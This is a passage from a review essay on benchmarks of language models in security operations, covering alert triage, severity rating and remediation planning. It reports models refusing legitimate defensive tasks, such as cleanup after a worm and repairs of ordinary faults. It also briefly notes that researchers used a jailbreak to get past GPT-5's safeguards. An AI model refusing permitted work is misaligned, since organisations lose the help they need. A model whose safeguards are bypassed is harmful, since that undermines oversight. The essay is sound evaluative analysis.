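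The Strategist's instructions are probably a large part of why it did so much better than ReAct, which also runs on GPT-4.1 and also gets five searches. They tell the model that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, that it should try other search terms when a search finds nothing, that finding no related events doesn't make an alert harmless, and that with scanning, the text of the alert may be the only evidence. If the five ordinary approaches didn't get the same advice (and it isn't clear that they did), part of the improvement comes from moving the threshold for escalation, which doesn't require debate between agents. The tidier format of the search results may also have helped.

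The advice about scanning may also be tailored to this test, because nearly all of the test's attack alerts come from scanning. The researchers refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. Excluding those alerts from the results was good practice, but the instructions could still be suited to one particular attack.

### How hard the test was

ALERT-BENCH has a more basic problem. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. One rule fires when the web server rejects a malformed request, and the other fires when it rejects several from the same source.

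| Method | Attacks caught, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 (59.6%) | 1 |
| AIDA | 218 (96.9%) | 12 |
| Escalate those two rules, dismiss everything else | 220 (97.8%) | 0 |

A filter that used only the rule number would therefore have beaten AIDA without running a single search, so a high score on this sample doesn't require a good investigation. The filter would be unsuitable for real use because web servers routinely reject malformed requests from harmless visitors and broken software, and it would escalate every one. It also relies on hindsight, since the models weren't shown which rules went with attacks.

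AIDA did much worse on the few attack alerts that the filter would also miss. It dismissed all three from the probing of network services and one of the two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate from. They are also the only attack alerts in the sample that don't belong to one large burst of web scanning. (In fairness, three of AIDA's seven misses had log lines identical to ones from harmless activity, so no system could have told them apart by their text alone.)

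AIDA's precision of 94.8% wouldn't carry over to a working SOC either, because nearly one in five alerts in this test was an attack. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. If it performed the same on 100,000 alerts, of which 10 were real attacks, analysts would get about 1,170 false alarms along with nine or ten attacks.

There is some evidence that the system works beyond this recording. On a second recording from the same family, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the intruder had tried only once during a long sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then approved the dismissal because they had the same incomplete evidence. Tsegai and colleagues report only AIDA's results on the second recording,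 so it is unclear how much better it was than a simpler method.

AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. AIDA caught only 61% of attacks with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B in the same roles. It caught all of them with Gemma4 31B, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. An organisation that adopted the design couldn't assume it would get the published miss rate.

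The bad results for the five ordinary approaches are probably more informative than the good result for AIDA. GPT-4.1 repeatedly closed alerts after learning nothing about them, even though the attacks in the test were, in hindsight, easy to separate from everything else. How often a current model would do this in a different network is unknown.

### When the evidence is supplied

Models look far better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark called SIABench. Its triage portion has 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. Each alert comes with a file of about 10,000 recorded network packets, which the model must analyse with standard tools to decide whether the alert is genuine.

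| Model | Attacks recognised, of 55 | Harmless alerts recognised, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 was right on 98% of the alerts from one collection and 97.1% of those from the other. The model still has to choose commands and interpret their output. But someone has already selected the right stretch of traffic, so the failure behind the 69 misses in which ReAct found nothing is very unlikely here. A harmless alert might also come with a file that contains no attack traffic, which would make the question much easier than on a busy network.

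The samples are also small. The second collection contains only five real attacks, and every model recognised four of them. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3% or 4%, which would mean thousands of false alarms among 100,000 alerts. GPT-5 also flagged the questions as a violation of OpenAI's usage policy, and Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to complete the tests. A SOC that relied on such a model would have to make sure the model didn't refuse to continue during an investigation.

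Part of the gap between the two benchmarks must come from GPT-5 being a better model than GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o-mini, which is older and smaller than GPT-4.1, recognised 85% of the attacks in SIABench, while GPT-4.1 caught at most 60% in ALERT-BENCH with the five ordinary approaches. This isn't a clean comparison, because GPT-4o-mini also called 34 of the 80 harmless alerts attacks, and GPT-4.1 caught 97% of the attacks when it ran inside AIDA. Nobody has run the same model on the same alerts with and without the evidence supplied, which would show how much difference the evidence makes.

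Longer investigations are harder. SIABench also has 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as what the attackers downloaded and how they hid it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered an average of 82% correctly but got every question right in only 8 incidents, about twice as many as would be expected if its errors were independent. One frequent cause of failure was a wrong early answer that made later questions impossible to answer. For example, if the model fails to extract a malicious file, it can't determine what the file did.

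### What a fixed workflow adds

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested the effect of structure more directly. They used half an hour of logs from a web server during an attack, half an hour from the same server when nothing was wrong, and an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four inexpensive models had to classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain.

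In the baseline version, a model received the alert and a summary of the network logs, with totals and the most frequent addresses, and gave its verdict. In the workflow version, it first chose up to four searches from a prepared list. It could add one database query of its own and always ran a keyword search through the server's other logs. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third either gave the verdict or started one more round of searches. The researchers ran each model 100 times on each half-hour.

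None of the models classified the attack as malicious in the baseline version. With the workflow, they did so in an average of 93% of runs, and GPT-5-mini did so every time. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* concludes that the same model, given the same data, went from useless to accurate almost entirely because of the structure around it.

But the workflow could read logs showing 286 failed sign-ins for a single account, while the baseline saw only the summary. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of following an orderly procedure from the effect of seeing the evidence. The instructions also named repeated sign-in failures as something to look for and suggested "failure" as a keyword, which nearly gave away the answer.

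"Missed every attack" also overstates how bad the baseline was. The paper's text says the models wrongly called the attack benign, but most verdicts in its table are "uncertain". If a SOC closes benign alerts and sends everything else to an analyst, the alerts with uncertain verdicts would reach the analyst.

| | Attack runs wrongly closed, of 400 | Harmless runs correctly closed, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
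| Baseline | 136 (34%) | 177 (44%) |
| Workflow | 7 (2%) | 226 (57%) |

The workflow still performs much better, but analysts would have to handle 43% of the harmless cases. GPT-5-mini, which looked best on the attack, labeled all 100 harmless runs uncertain, so it would have saved the analysts no work.

The runs also repeat one attack and one quiet period, so they measure how consistent the models are but show very little about how they would handle a different attack. Eilertsen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and want it tested on real alerts and more varied attacks. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) provides some independent support for their main idea. It covers 30 defensive tasks and finds that models do better when led through standard steps than when left to reason freely.

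In ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, the more elaborate procedures did worse than the simplest. This is probably because the procedures differ in what they add. The prepared searches in the Oslo workflow brought the model new and relevant records, while Self-Refine mostly had the model reread what it already had. AIDA's figures also fit this explanation. It hit at least one empty search in only ten of the 225 attack investigations, while each of the five ordinary approaches did so in 97 or more. A procedure probably helps to the extent that it gets the right records to the model, which requires someone to know roughly which records those are.

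### With no alert to start from

The task is harder still without an alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models a database of raw Windows logs with no hints and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. According to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*, no model reached the 50% pass mark. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with an average of 46%, and every model missed whole categories of attack. Kumar runs Simbian, a company that sells AI for security operations, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't good enough on their own. The benchmark also tests threat hunting rather than triage, and its pass mark is arbitrary. The result is still relevant to an agent that has to work out how far an intruder has got, because the original alert won't identify the other machines the intruder reached.

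That test included Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in any of these studies. A search found no triage test of models released since mid-2026. The weakest results above come from models that are now well behind the best available, and SIABench suggests that newer models improve quickly on this kind of work. GPT-4.1's 40% is therefore a poor estimate of what a current model would miss. Current models may still treat an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong, but checking this would require running them on a test like ALERT-BENCH.

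### What triage benchmarks fail to measure

All of the triage tests count alerts, but a SOC is trying to stop incidents. The 126 alerts about guessed directory names describe one intruder repeating one action, and if a system escalates any of them, a competent analyst will probably find the rest. A system that misses 40% of attack alerts could therefore miss no incidents, or it could miss the only one that matters, because an intruder who gains administrator rights may set off just one or two alerts. A plain miss rate gives each of those alerts the same weight as one more rejected web request. These tests don't examine the separate ability to rank alerts by seriousness.

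SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, an undated review by a security vendor's research group, criticises four earlier benchmarks because none measures how long it takes to detect or contain an attack, and most turn the work into exam questions, whose writers have already decided what to ask and which evidence is relevant. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for catching malicious insiders, criticises multiple-choice tests on similar grounds and instead has models read a raw 51-day stream of simulated company records.

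SentinelLABS also objects that all current benchmarks rely on language models to write the questions or grade the answers, often models from the same vendor as those being tested. This is no longer true of every benchmark, since ALERT-BENCH scores decisions against hidden labels taken from the recorded attack. But other objections in the review apply to ALERT-BENCH, which presents alerts one at a time, with clean logs and no queue. Wrong escalations don't delay later investigations, and the intruder gets no further when an alert is wrongly dismissed.

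The recordings also leave out most of what people know about their own organisation. ALERT-BENCH has no calendar or change records, for example, so the model couldn't check for booked maintenance. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding such sources, which could help a good deal with harmless alerts but would also give the model more information that it could wrongly take as reassuring. The intruders in these recordings also didn't know that a language model would be reading the logs, so the tests don't measure how easily an intruder could write evidence to mislead it.

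None of these studies gave the same alerts to human analysts, so a SOC can't judge from a model's miss rate, even one measured perfectly, whether handing its triage to the model would make the results better or worse.

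## Tests of severity rating

Judging severity is a separate task from deciding whether an alert is real. In tests of severity judgment, language models do poorly at setting the priority of alerts and rather better at scoring the severity of software flaws. Neither task is quite the one an agent faces during an incident, and people could reasonably dispute many of the "correct" answers in both.

### What the alert leaves out

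Suppose an alert reports that someone has created an administrator account on a server named SRV-14. The alert leaves out much of what an analyst needs to rate the incident's severity, and some of that information may not be in any log. An inventory may list what SRV-14 does and what data it holds, but perhaps only the person who runs the service knows who depends on it.

Official scales depend on the same facts. The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, introduced in 2016, runs from level 0, an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, to level 5, an emergency that threatens lives, government stability or wide-scale essential services. An incident reaches level 3, "high", when it is likely to have a demonstrable effect on public health, the economy, national security or something comparable. The same malware could be level 1 at a shop and level 4 at a water company, because the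 attacker's technique doesn't determine the level. Most incidents at an ordinary company would be at the bottom of this scale, so a SOC needs a finer one of its own.

A legal duty to report can also depend on facts outside the alert. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify its regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Whether the SRV-14 incident must be reported depends on whose data the server held and whether the intruder could read it. If an agent rates the incident "low", the people who would recognise the duty to report may not see it.

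### Eight models and 178 alerts

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge whether each alert was a real attack and whether its priority was low, medium, high or critical. They scored the two judgements separately.

The alerts came from a laboratory network of six virtual machines. The researchers first collected false alarms while the network was clean, adding a few harmless actions that look suspicious, such as an administrator mistyping a password. They then ran simulated attacks using techniques common in real intrusions. They kept 178 of the 65,567 alerts, 104 from attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Of the 178 alerts, 136 were low priority, 12 medium, 25 high and five critical.

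The table gives the results as counts, with high and critical combined as "severe".

| Model | Attacks recognised, of 104 | False alarms, of 74 | Severe alerts rated severe, of 30 | Other alerts rated severe, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 100 | 67 | 30 | 123 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 54 | 25 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 52 | 21 | 57 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 97 | 25 | 23 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96 | 40 | 23 | 100 |
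| GPT-4.1 mini | 86 | 41 | 16 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 22 | 14 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 58 | 8 | 11 | 59 |

Five of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the attacks, though most of those five also raised many false alarms. The models did much worse at assigning priority. Olmo 3 found all 30 severe alerts, but only by rating 153 of the 178 alerts severe. GPT-4o mini found 25 of the 30 and rated 94 alerts severe, so an analyst who started with those would have more than half the queue to read.

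Precision on severe alerts ranged from 16% to 27%. Since 30 of the 178 alerts were severe, assigning the label at random would give a precision of about 17%. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 27%, which is better than chance but not by enough to make the ranking very useful. DeepSeek-Reasoner was slightly below chance.

The models had even more difficulty with the individual severity levels. Seven of the eight identified only one of the five critical alerts as critical, and DeepSeek-Chat identified two. No model recognised more than three of the 12 medium alerts, and three models recognised none. These groups are too small to give reliable error rates, but all eight models failed to recognise most of the medium alerts.

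### Whose priorities were they?

The alerts' priorities come from the numerical level that the detection tool attaches to each rule. No analyst chose them, although the paper's abstract describes the alerts as "manually labeled". Levels 0 to 6 counted as low, 7 to 11 as medium, 12 to 14 as high, and 15 or more as critical. The person who wrote a rule chose its level without knowing which machine would trigger it or what else would be happening there.

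Because the labels are the tool's default levels, some of the models' mistakes are doubtful. Only 42 alerts had a priority above low, yet 104 came from attacks, so at least 62 attack alerts must have been labelled "low". A model that recognised one of those attacks and rated it "high" would be marked wrong for overrating it, though some SOC managers would agree with the model. The low precision therefore measures disagreement with the default levels, and an unknown part of that disagreement is a difference of opinion.

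Rieger and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that busy SOCs do use these levels as a starting point, and that using them avoids the variation between human raters. Both points are fair, but a SOC doesn't need a language model to reproduce the rule's level, because it can read that level off the alert. A model would be worth having only if it could correct the level for the circumstances. This test didn't give it the information to do so, because each alert came without earlier or later events or any information about the machine's importance.

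The researchers also kept the instructions minimal. They told the model to act as an analyst's assistant and named the four severity levels without defining them. They wanted a lower bound on what models can do without help, and a SOC that supplied its own definitions might get much better agreement.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

Most of the other evidence concerns software flaws, for which there is a published scoring method and a large supply of past ratings. CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for flaws, combines eight judgements in its basic score. Four describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw. They cover where the attacker must be (on a network or at the keyboard, for instance), how complex the attack is, what account privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, that is, whether an attacker could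 read data, change it or stop the system. The last, called scope, records whether the harm can spread beyond the flawed component.

Each answer has a numerical weight. In version 3.1, if the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

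The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. (A flaw with no impact scores 0.)

One example is a flaw that an attacker can use over the network (0.85), with a simple attack (0.77), no account (0.85) and no action by a victim (0.85), and that does high damage of all three kinds (0.56 each). Its exploitability is 3.89 and its impact is 5.87, which gives a score of 9.8. The next two rows of the table each change one answer.

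| Reading of the flaw | Weight that changes | Exploitability | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account needed, simple attack | none | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low-privilege account needed | 0.85 becomes 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Complex attack | 0.77 becomes 0.44 | 2.22 | 8.1 | High |

Scores of 9 and above are critical and scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, so misreading a single field moves this flaw into a different class. This can matter because some service agreements require suppliers to fix critical flaws within a short period, such as 15 days.

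Researchers test models against the basic CVSS score, which rates a flaw rather than an incident. It describes what an attacker could do with the flaw on a typical system, whether or not anyone has tried. An incident has a particular victim and may involve no flaw. The British Library's attackers, for example, most likely got in with an administrator's credentials, which have no CVSS score. CVSS also has "environmental" fields that let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, but public databases publish only the basic score.

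### Scoring 31,000 flaws from their descriptions

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models filled in the eight CVSS fields from written descriptions of more than 31,000 publicly catalogued flaws. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. The researchers left out each flaw's catalogue number because, in a trial with 1,000 records, the models used it to recall the published answer.

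GPT-5 did best, averaging 79% per field. The comparison column shows how often always giving the most common answer would be correct.

| Field | GPT-5 correct | Commonest answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
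| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

The models clearly extract a lot of useful information from the descriptions, but they are weak on the two fields in the worked example. On attack complexity, GPT-5 was less than one percentage point better than always answering "low", and the other five models were worse than that. On privileges, the models often confused "none" with "low", which is the difference between a score of 9.8 and one of 8.8.

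An average accuracy of 79% per field can also produce many wrong scores. If errors in the eight fields were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher because some fields are correlated. Not every field error changes the severity class, however.

The models also tended to fail on the same records. All six were wrong about availability on the same 28.7% of records, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about 0.4%. (The paper also gives 17.9% for attack complexity, but that can't be a share of all records, since GPT-5 got only 15.3% wrong, so the exact overlap is uncertain.) With so many shared errors, voting can't help much. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to combine the six models' answers, and the best combination for each field averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone on the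 same test records.

The researchers attribute the errors to the descriptions, which often omit whether an attacker needs an account or how the system has to be configured. That is plausible, and it would explain why unrelated models fail on the same descriptions. But part of their evidence is GPT-4o's explanation of its own errors, and such explanations are weak evidence of the cause. Neither longer descriptions nor added codes for the affected product and the type of flaw produced better ratings. Incorrect reference scores would also cause these shared failures, since every model that read the description correctly would be marked wrong.

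### From single fields to a severity class

Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, did calculate the final class. They collected 6,446 reports of flaws in 1,986 open-source projects, trained on the older reports and tested on the newest tenth. The table uses F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. LightGBM is a conventional classifier, and EAVA is the researchers' own system.

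| System | Average over the eight fields | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.781 | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.783 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.778 | 0.572 |
| LightGBM | 0.819 | 0.572 |
| EAVA | 0.874 | 0.672 |

The three general models are about equally accurate on individual fields but differ widely in how often they put a flaw in the right severity class. Average accuracy per field is a poor guide to accuracy on the class because some fields affect the score more than others, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

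The general models did poorly partly because they lacked information about the scoring conventions. In stored cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker leaves a malicious script on a website, and the script later runs in visitors' browsers. The scope of this flaw is always "changed", because the flaw is in the server and the harm occurs in the browser. Without examples in the instructions, the best of the three models rated the scope correctly for 11 of 72 such flaws. In one case, the model described the attack correctly but rated the scope as unchanged, on the grounds that the same application managed both parts. With similar examples in the instructions, the best result rose to 59.

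EAVA teaches those conventions to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model first receives past flaws with their correct answers and writes out the reasoning that leads to each answer. The small model learns to imitate that reasoning, then rates flaws by itself and gets a larger reward the closer its answer is to the published one. At test time, other models summarise long code extracts, screenshots and the purpose of the affected software before the small model rates the flaw. The small model did better than the much larger general models. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a larger model that lacked this training but could look up similar past flaws, the class score fell to 0.584.

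An F1 of 0.672 is still too low for a system to rate severity unchecked, at least where the rating decides what gets fixed first. The researchers accept this and designed EAVA to show its evidence so that an analyst can check the answer.

### Severity from a fragment of code

Models had even less information in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an industrial case study with co-authors from the network equipment maker Cisco. The researchers wanted to know whether a company could rate flaws with small models on its own machines, without sending confidential code to an outside provider. The models had to predict the CVSS score from 50 to 300 characters of C or C++ code. The code came from a public collection, and the researchers used the company's data only to check that the two sets of scores had a similar spread.

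The best result was a mean squared error of 3.08, from GPT-4o mini, an outside model included for comparison. The true scores in that test had a standard deviation of 1.79, so always guessing their average would have given an error of about 3.2. GPT-4o mini had therefore learned almost nothing useful from the code. The best results for the two local CodeLlama models, 4.90 and 5.86, were worse than guessing the average.

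The paper's conclusion that small local models can come close to the external one is therefore less encouraging than it sounds. GPT-4o mini and the larger CodeLlama also almost never rated any flaw "critical". A model that gives only mid-scale ratings can have a fairly low average error and still miss every flaw that needs urgent attention.

These results are unsurprising, because a 300-character fragment rarely shows whether an attacker can reach the code from the internet. But they show that a model will usually produce a severity score even when it has too little information to justify one.

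### How much people disagree

The reference ratings in these studies are other people's judgements, and people often disagree about severity. Pan and colleagues mention a flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database scores 8.8 (high) and the security company Snyk scores 5.5 (medium). Individuals are inconsistent too. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again.

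That 68% is the share of people who changed at least one rating, even if they rated dozens of fields. GPT-5's 21% error rate is the share of fields where its answer differed from the published one, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the model is better.

In a small experiment by Pan and colleagues, eight security practitioners rated 40 flaws, a total of 320 fields, after seeing EAVA's answers and evidence. EAVA had matched the database on 284 fields and differed on 36. The practitioners chose the database's answer in only 12 of those 36. In 18 of the other 24, the researchers found that the public information didn't determine a single answer or that the database might be wrong. One of these concerned a flaw that lets an attacker read and change files outside the intended folder. The database rates its impact on availability as high, although the report of the flaw mentions none,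 and both Snyk and EAVA answered "none".

Up to half of EAVA's 36 apparent errors may not be errors. The researchers also conclude that EAVA is unlikely to mislead analysts, but this is less convincing. In two-thirds of the cases where EAVA's answer differed from the database's, the practitioners' answer did too. No comparison group rated the flaws without first seeing EAVA's answer, so the experiment can't show whether the practitioners agreed with EAVA on the merits or simply followed it.

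Disagreement between people limits the score any model could get, but it doesn't explain all of the failures. The convention on cross-site scripting is clear, and general models got it wrong most of the time until they saw examples. Disagreement also doesn't explain why a model would never answer "critical". The correct rating is most uncertain for the middle levels, where Rieger and colleagues note that even human experts lack clear boundaries.

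None of the four studies made a fair comparison between people and models. A fair comparison would give both the same cases and information, have both rate each case twice, and measure how often each agreed with the reference and with itself.

### Repeated ratings and added context

A severity rating that changes from run to run is hard to use, even if it is right on average. Rieger and colleagues ran each model once, so their results don't show how stable its priorities were. Jafarikhah and colleagues used the models' least random settings where they could, which makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

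Small changes to a model's instructions can affect its accuracy more than random variation does. When Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues told the larger CodeLlama model to act as a vulnerability inspector, gave it the range of the scale and added a description of each example, its mean squared error rose from 10.3 to 27.6, even with almost no randomness in its output. Telling it to reply with only a number brought the error down to 9.1. These are old and small models, and current ones probably depend less on the wording. An organisation would still have to test its own instructions, and retest them whenever it changed the model.

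Added context sometimes helps. One flaw in the file-sharing program Nextcloud could make synchronised folders readable and writable by every user. The report alone doesn't make clear whether an attacker has to be on the same computer, but knowing that Nextcloud is a cloud storage service suggests an attack over the network. The database also lists the flaw as "network", which gives it a score of 9.1 (critical), while "local" would give 7.7 (high). Across the whole test set, though, adding a summary of each project's purpose raised EAVA's class score only from 0.646 to 0.672.

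Context about a product is the same for everyone who uses it, but an incident rating needs context about one organisation, such as whether SRV-14 runs the payroll. Rieger and colleagues suspect that the lack of this context is one reason their models couldn't separate medium alerts from high ones, but they didn't test this. An agent in a working SOC could look up the server in an inventory and search other machines for the same intruder, which none of the models in these four studies could do. It might therefore rate incidents considerably better than they rated alerts, if the inventory is up to date and the agent doesn't stop searching too early. If the inventory still lists SRV-14 as a test machine, reading the alert more carefully won't correct the rating.

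## Tests of remediation planning

Repairing a compromised server takes more than a correct severity rating. Researchers test whether models can do it in two ways. Some have a model write a repair plan, which graders then mark. Others let an agent change a running system, then check whether the system works. Models leave repairs unfinished in both kinds of test, and in the tests on running systems, an agent can take every correct action and still fail.

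### Ten servers and 280 checkpoints

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten cloud servers that the researchers had set up and then broken into. They chose attacks to resemble those on 372 real compromised servers. On eight of the ten servers, the attacker ran a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency.

For each server, the model received a read-only copy of the disk, the alerts from a security product and that product's scans for known flaws and weak settings. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions triggered alerts, so the model had to find traces of the rest on the disk. It then wrote reports on the intrusion, the flaws and the weak settings, and a repair plan.

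Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, such as a malicious scheduled job or a leaked password. Each checkpoint carries up to three marks for detection, one each for finding the problem, citing evidence and linking it to the right cause. It also carries up to two marks for planning, one for a technically correct fix and one for completeness, meaning the plan covers verification, edge cases and side effects. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

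| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers only) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

All 23 models scored higher on detection (about 67% on average) than on planning (about 47%). No model fully solved any server. GPT-5.5 had the highest detection score for any server, 96.5%, on one that the attacker had entered through a famous flaw in the logging software Log4j, but its repair plan for that server scored 33.3%.

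Some plans failed because the model never found what it needed to remove. The models averaged 75.4% at detecting the attacker's files, processes and network addresses, but only 58.8% at detecting persistence, the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a reboot or cleanup. These often leave no running process to notice. A conventional disk scanner did far worse, scoring 2.1% on persistence.

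### Correct commands and unfinished repairs

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between detection and planning to incomplete fixes, not wrong commands. A typical plan stops the malicious process and deletes its file, but leaves out replacing the leaked passwords, blocking the outbound connection or checking that the legitimate service still works.

On one Windows server, the attacker got in by guessing a weak helpdesk password. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing that password. Most of the other plans removed the service and scheduled task that the attacker had installed, but left the weak password in place. On the other Windows server, many models found a back door in the database, but the plans scored close to zero for removing it.

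The marks fit this explanation better for some models than for others. A correct but incomplete fix should earn one mark out of two. On a server where the attacker had guessed the administrator's password, GPT-5.5 got full marks for detecting the mining process, but its plan for stopping that process averaged 0.33, so two of the three graders must have given it zero. The plan may have been wrong or too vague, and the combined mark doesn't show which.

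### One server after the miner has gone

One of the ten servers ran Docker, software that runs programs in separate packages called containers. Docker's remote control interface was open to the internet without a password. The attacker used it to start a container with access to the server's whole disk, and so took over the server. The attacker installed a miner disguised as a Docker health tool and left five ways back in: a login key, a scheduled job, a system service, a command in a start-up file and a container that kept running.

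The security product raised three alerts, for the miner, the scheduled job and the system service. Its scans reported no flaws or weak settings, so the model had to find the open interface itself.

All 23 models found the miner, and all but one earned at least half marks for their plan to stop it. Every plan also earned at least half marks for closing the open interface. But a developer's account belonged to the group of users allowed to control Docker, and anyone in that group can start the same kind of container and take over the server. Nine of the 23 plans got no marks for dealing with this second weakness. Most got none for blocking the miner's outbound connection either, and hardly any included a check that the company's own container still worked after the cleanup.

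Suppose the company followed one of the weaker plans and closed the ticket with the note "miner removed, interface closed". The note would be true, the three alerts would have stopped, and scans would still find nothing. But somebody who stole the developer's password could still take over the server, and a new miner could still connect to the outside. The company's own service might also be down, because restarting Docker can stop running containers.

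The closed ticket could also mislead whoever handles the next alert from that server. An analyst who believes a colleague has already removed the intruder may treat new activity as a harmless leftover. An agent that looks up past incidents could make the same mistake.

### When the model refuses

Claude Opus 4.7 refused the task on every attempt for one of the ten servers and produced no report. The attacker had installed a malicious JavaScript package on that server containing a worm, which scanned the internal network, collected passwords and keys, and copied itself into other projects. Wang and colleagues left this server out of the model's average, so its scores cover nine servers while the other models' scores cover ten.

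Opus 4.7 still has the best averages when all the models are compared on those nine servers. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its detection score from 79.0% to 71.1% and move it from first place to eighth. Its planning score would fall to 59.2%, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about level with GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Which average is more useful depends on the organisation. If an analyst or another model can take over, a refusal causes some delay, but an organisation that relies on Opus 4.7 alone would have no plan.

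The older Opus 4.6 scored 81.5% for detection on the same server, so the case wasn't too hard for these models. The refusal probably came from safeguards against helping attackers. To clean up after a worm, a model has to read the worm's code and work out how it spreads, and an attacker might ask for the same analysis.

Safeguards can also interrupt work unrelated to an attack. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair ordinary faults in business software and still got occasional refusals on cybersecurity grounds. Retrying usually worked, although it didn't help Opus 4.7 with the worm. The researchers counted a task as failed after three retries.

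A refusal is easy to notice, unlike a missing step in a confidently worded plan. But like a model's other errors, a refusal could simultaneously affect many organisations that use the same model, for example during a worm outbreak.

### What the planning marks measure

The models in SecRespond wrote plans but executed nothing. A plan could therefore lose no marks even if one of its commands had the wrong file name, would fail halfway through or would take down a service, unless a grader noticed the problem in the text. The grading instructions require a zero for dangerous advice that comes without a warning, but a grader can't predict every consequence of running a plan just by reading it.

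The task instructions for the eight Linux servers specified a structured plan with priorities, but not a check after each fix. Because the completeness mark depends on those checks, a plan that would remove every trace of the attack could lose half its marks for leaving them out. GPT-5.5's score of 36.0% therefore doesn't mean that 36% of its repairs would work.

The gap between detection and planning scores also depends partly on the two scoring scales. A model that finds a problem and cites evidence but gets the cause wrong scores 67% for detection, while one that proposes the right fix but omits the checks scores 50% for planning, though neither result is obviously worse.

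Wang and colleagues also tested whether a written procedure helps. The procedure used general routines for investigation and repair from a working incident-response product, with no added facts about the ten servers. With it, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved on persistence, where its detection score rose from 68% to 88% and its planning score from 49% to 75%.

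Such large gains suggest that many models could write much better plans if they were told what a complete plan should contain. But the procedure included templates for remediation plans, so it may also have shown the models what the graders wanted to see. The procedure also sometimes made results worse. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server, probably because the model checked the places the procedure listed and then stopped.

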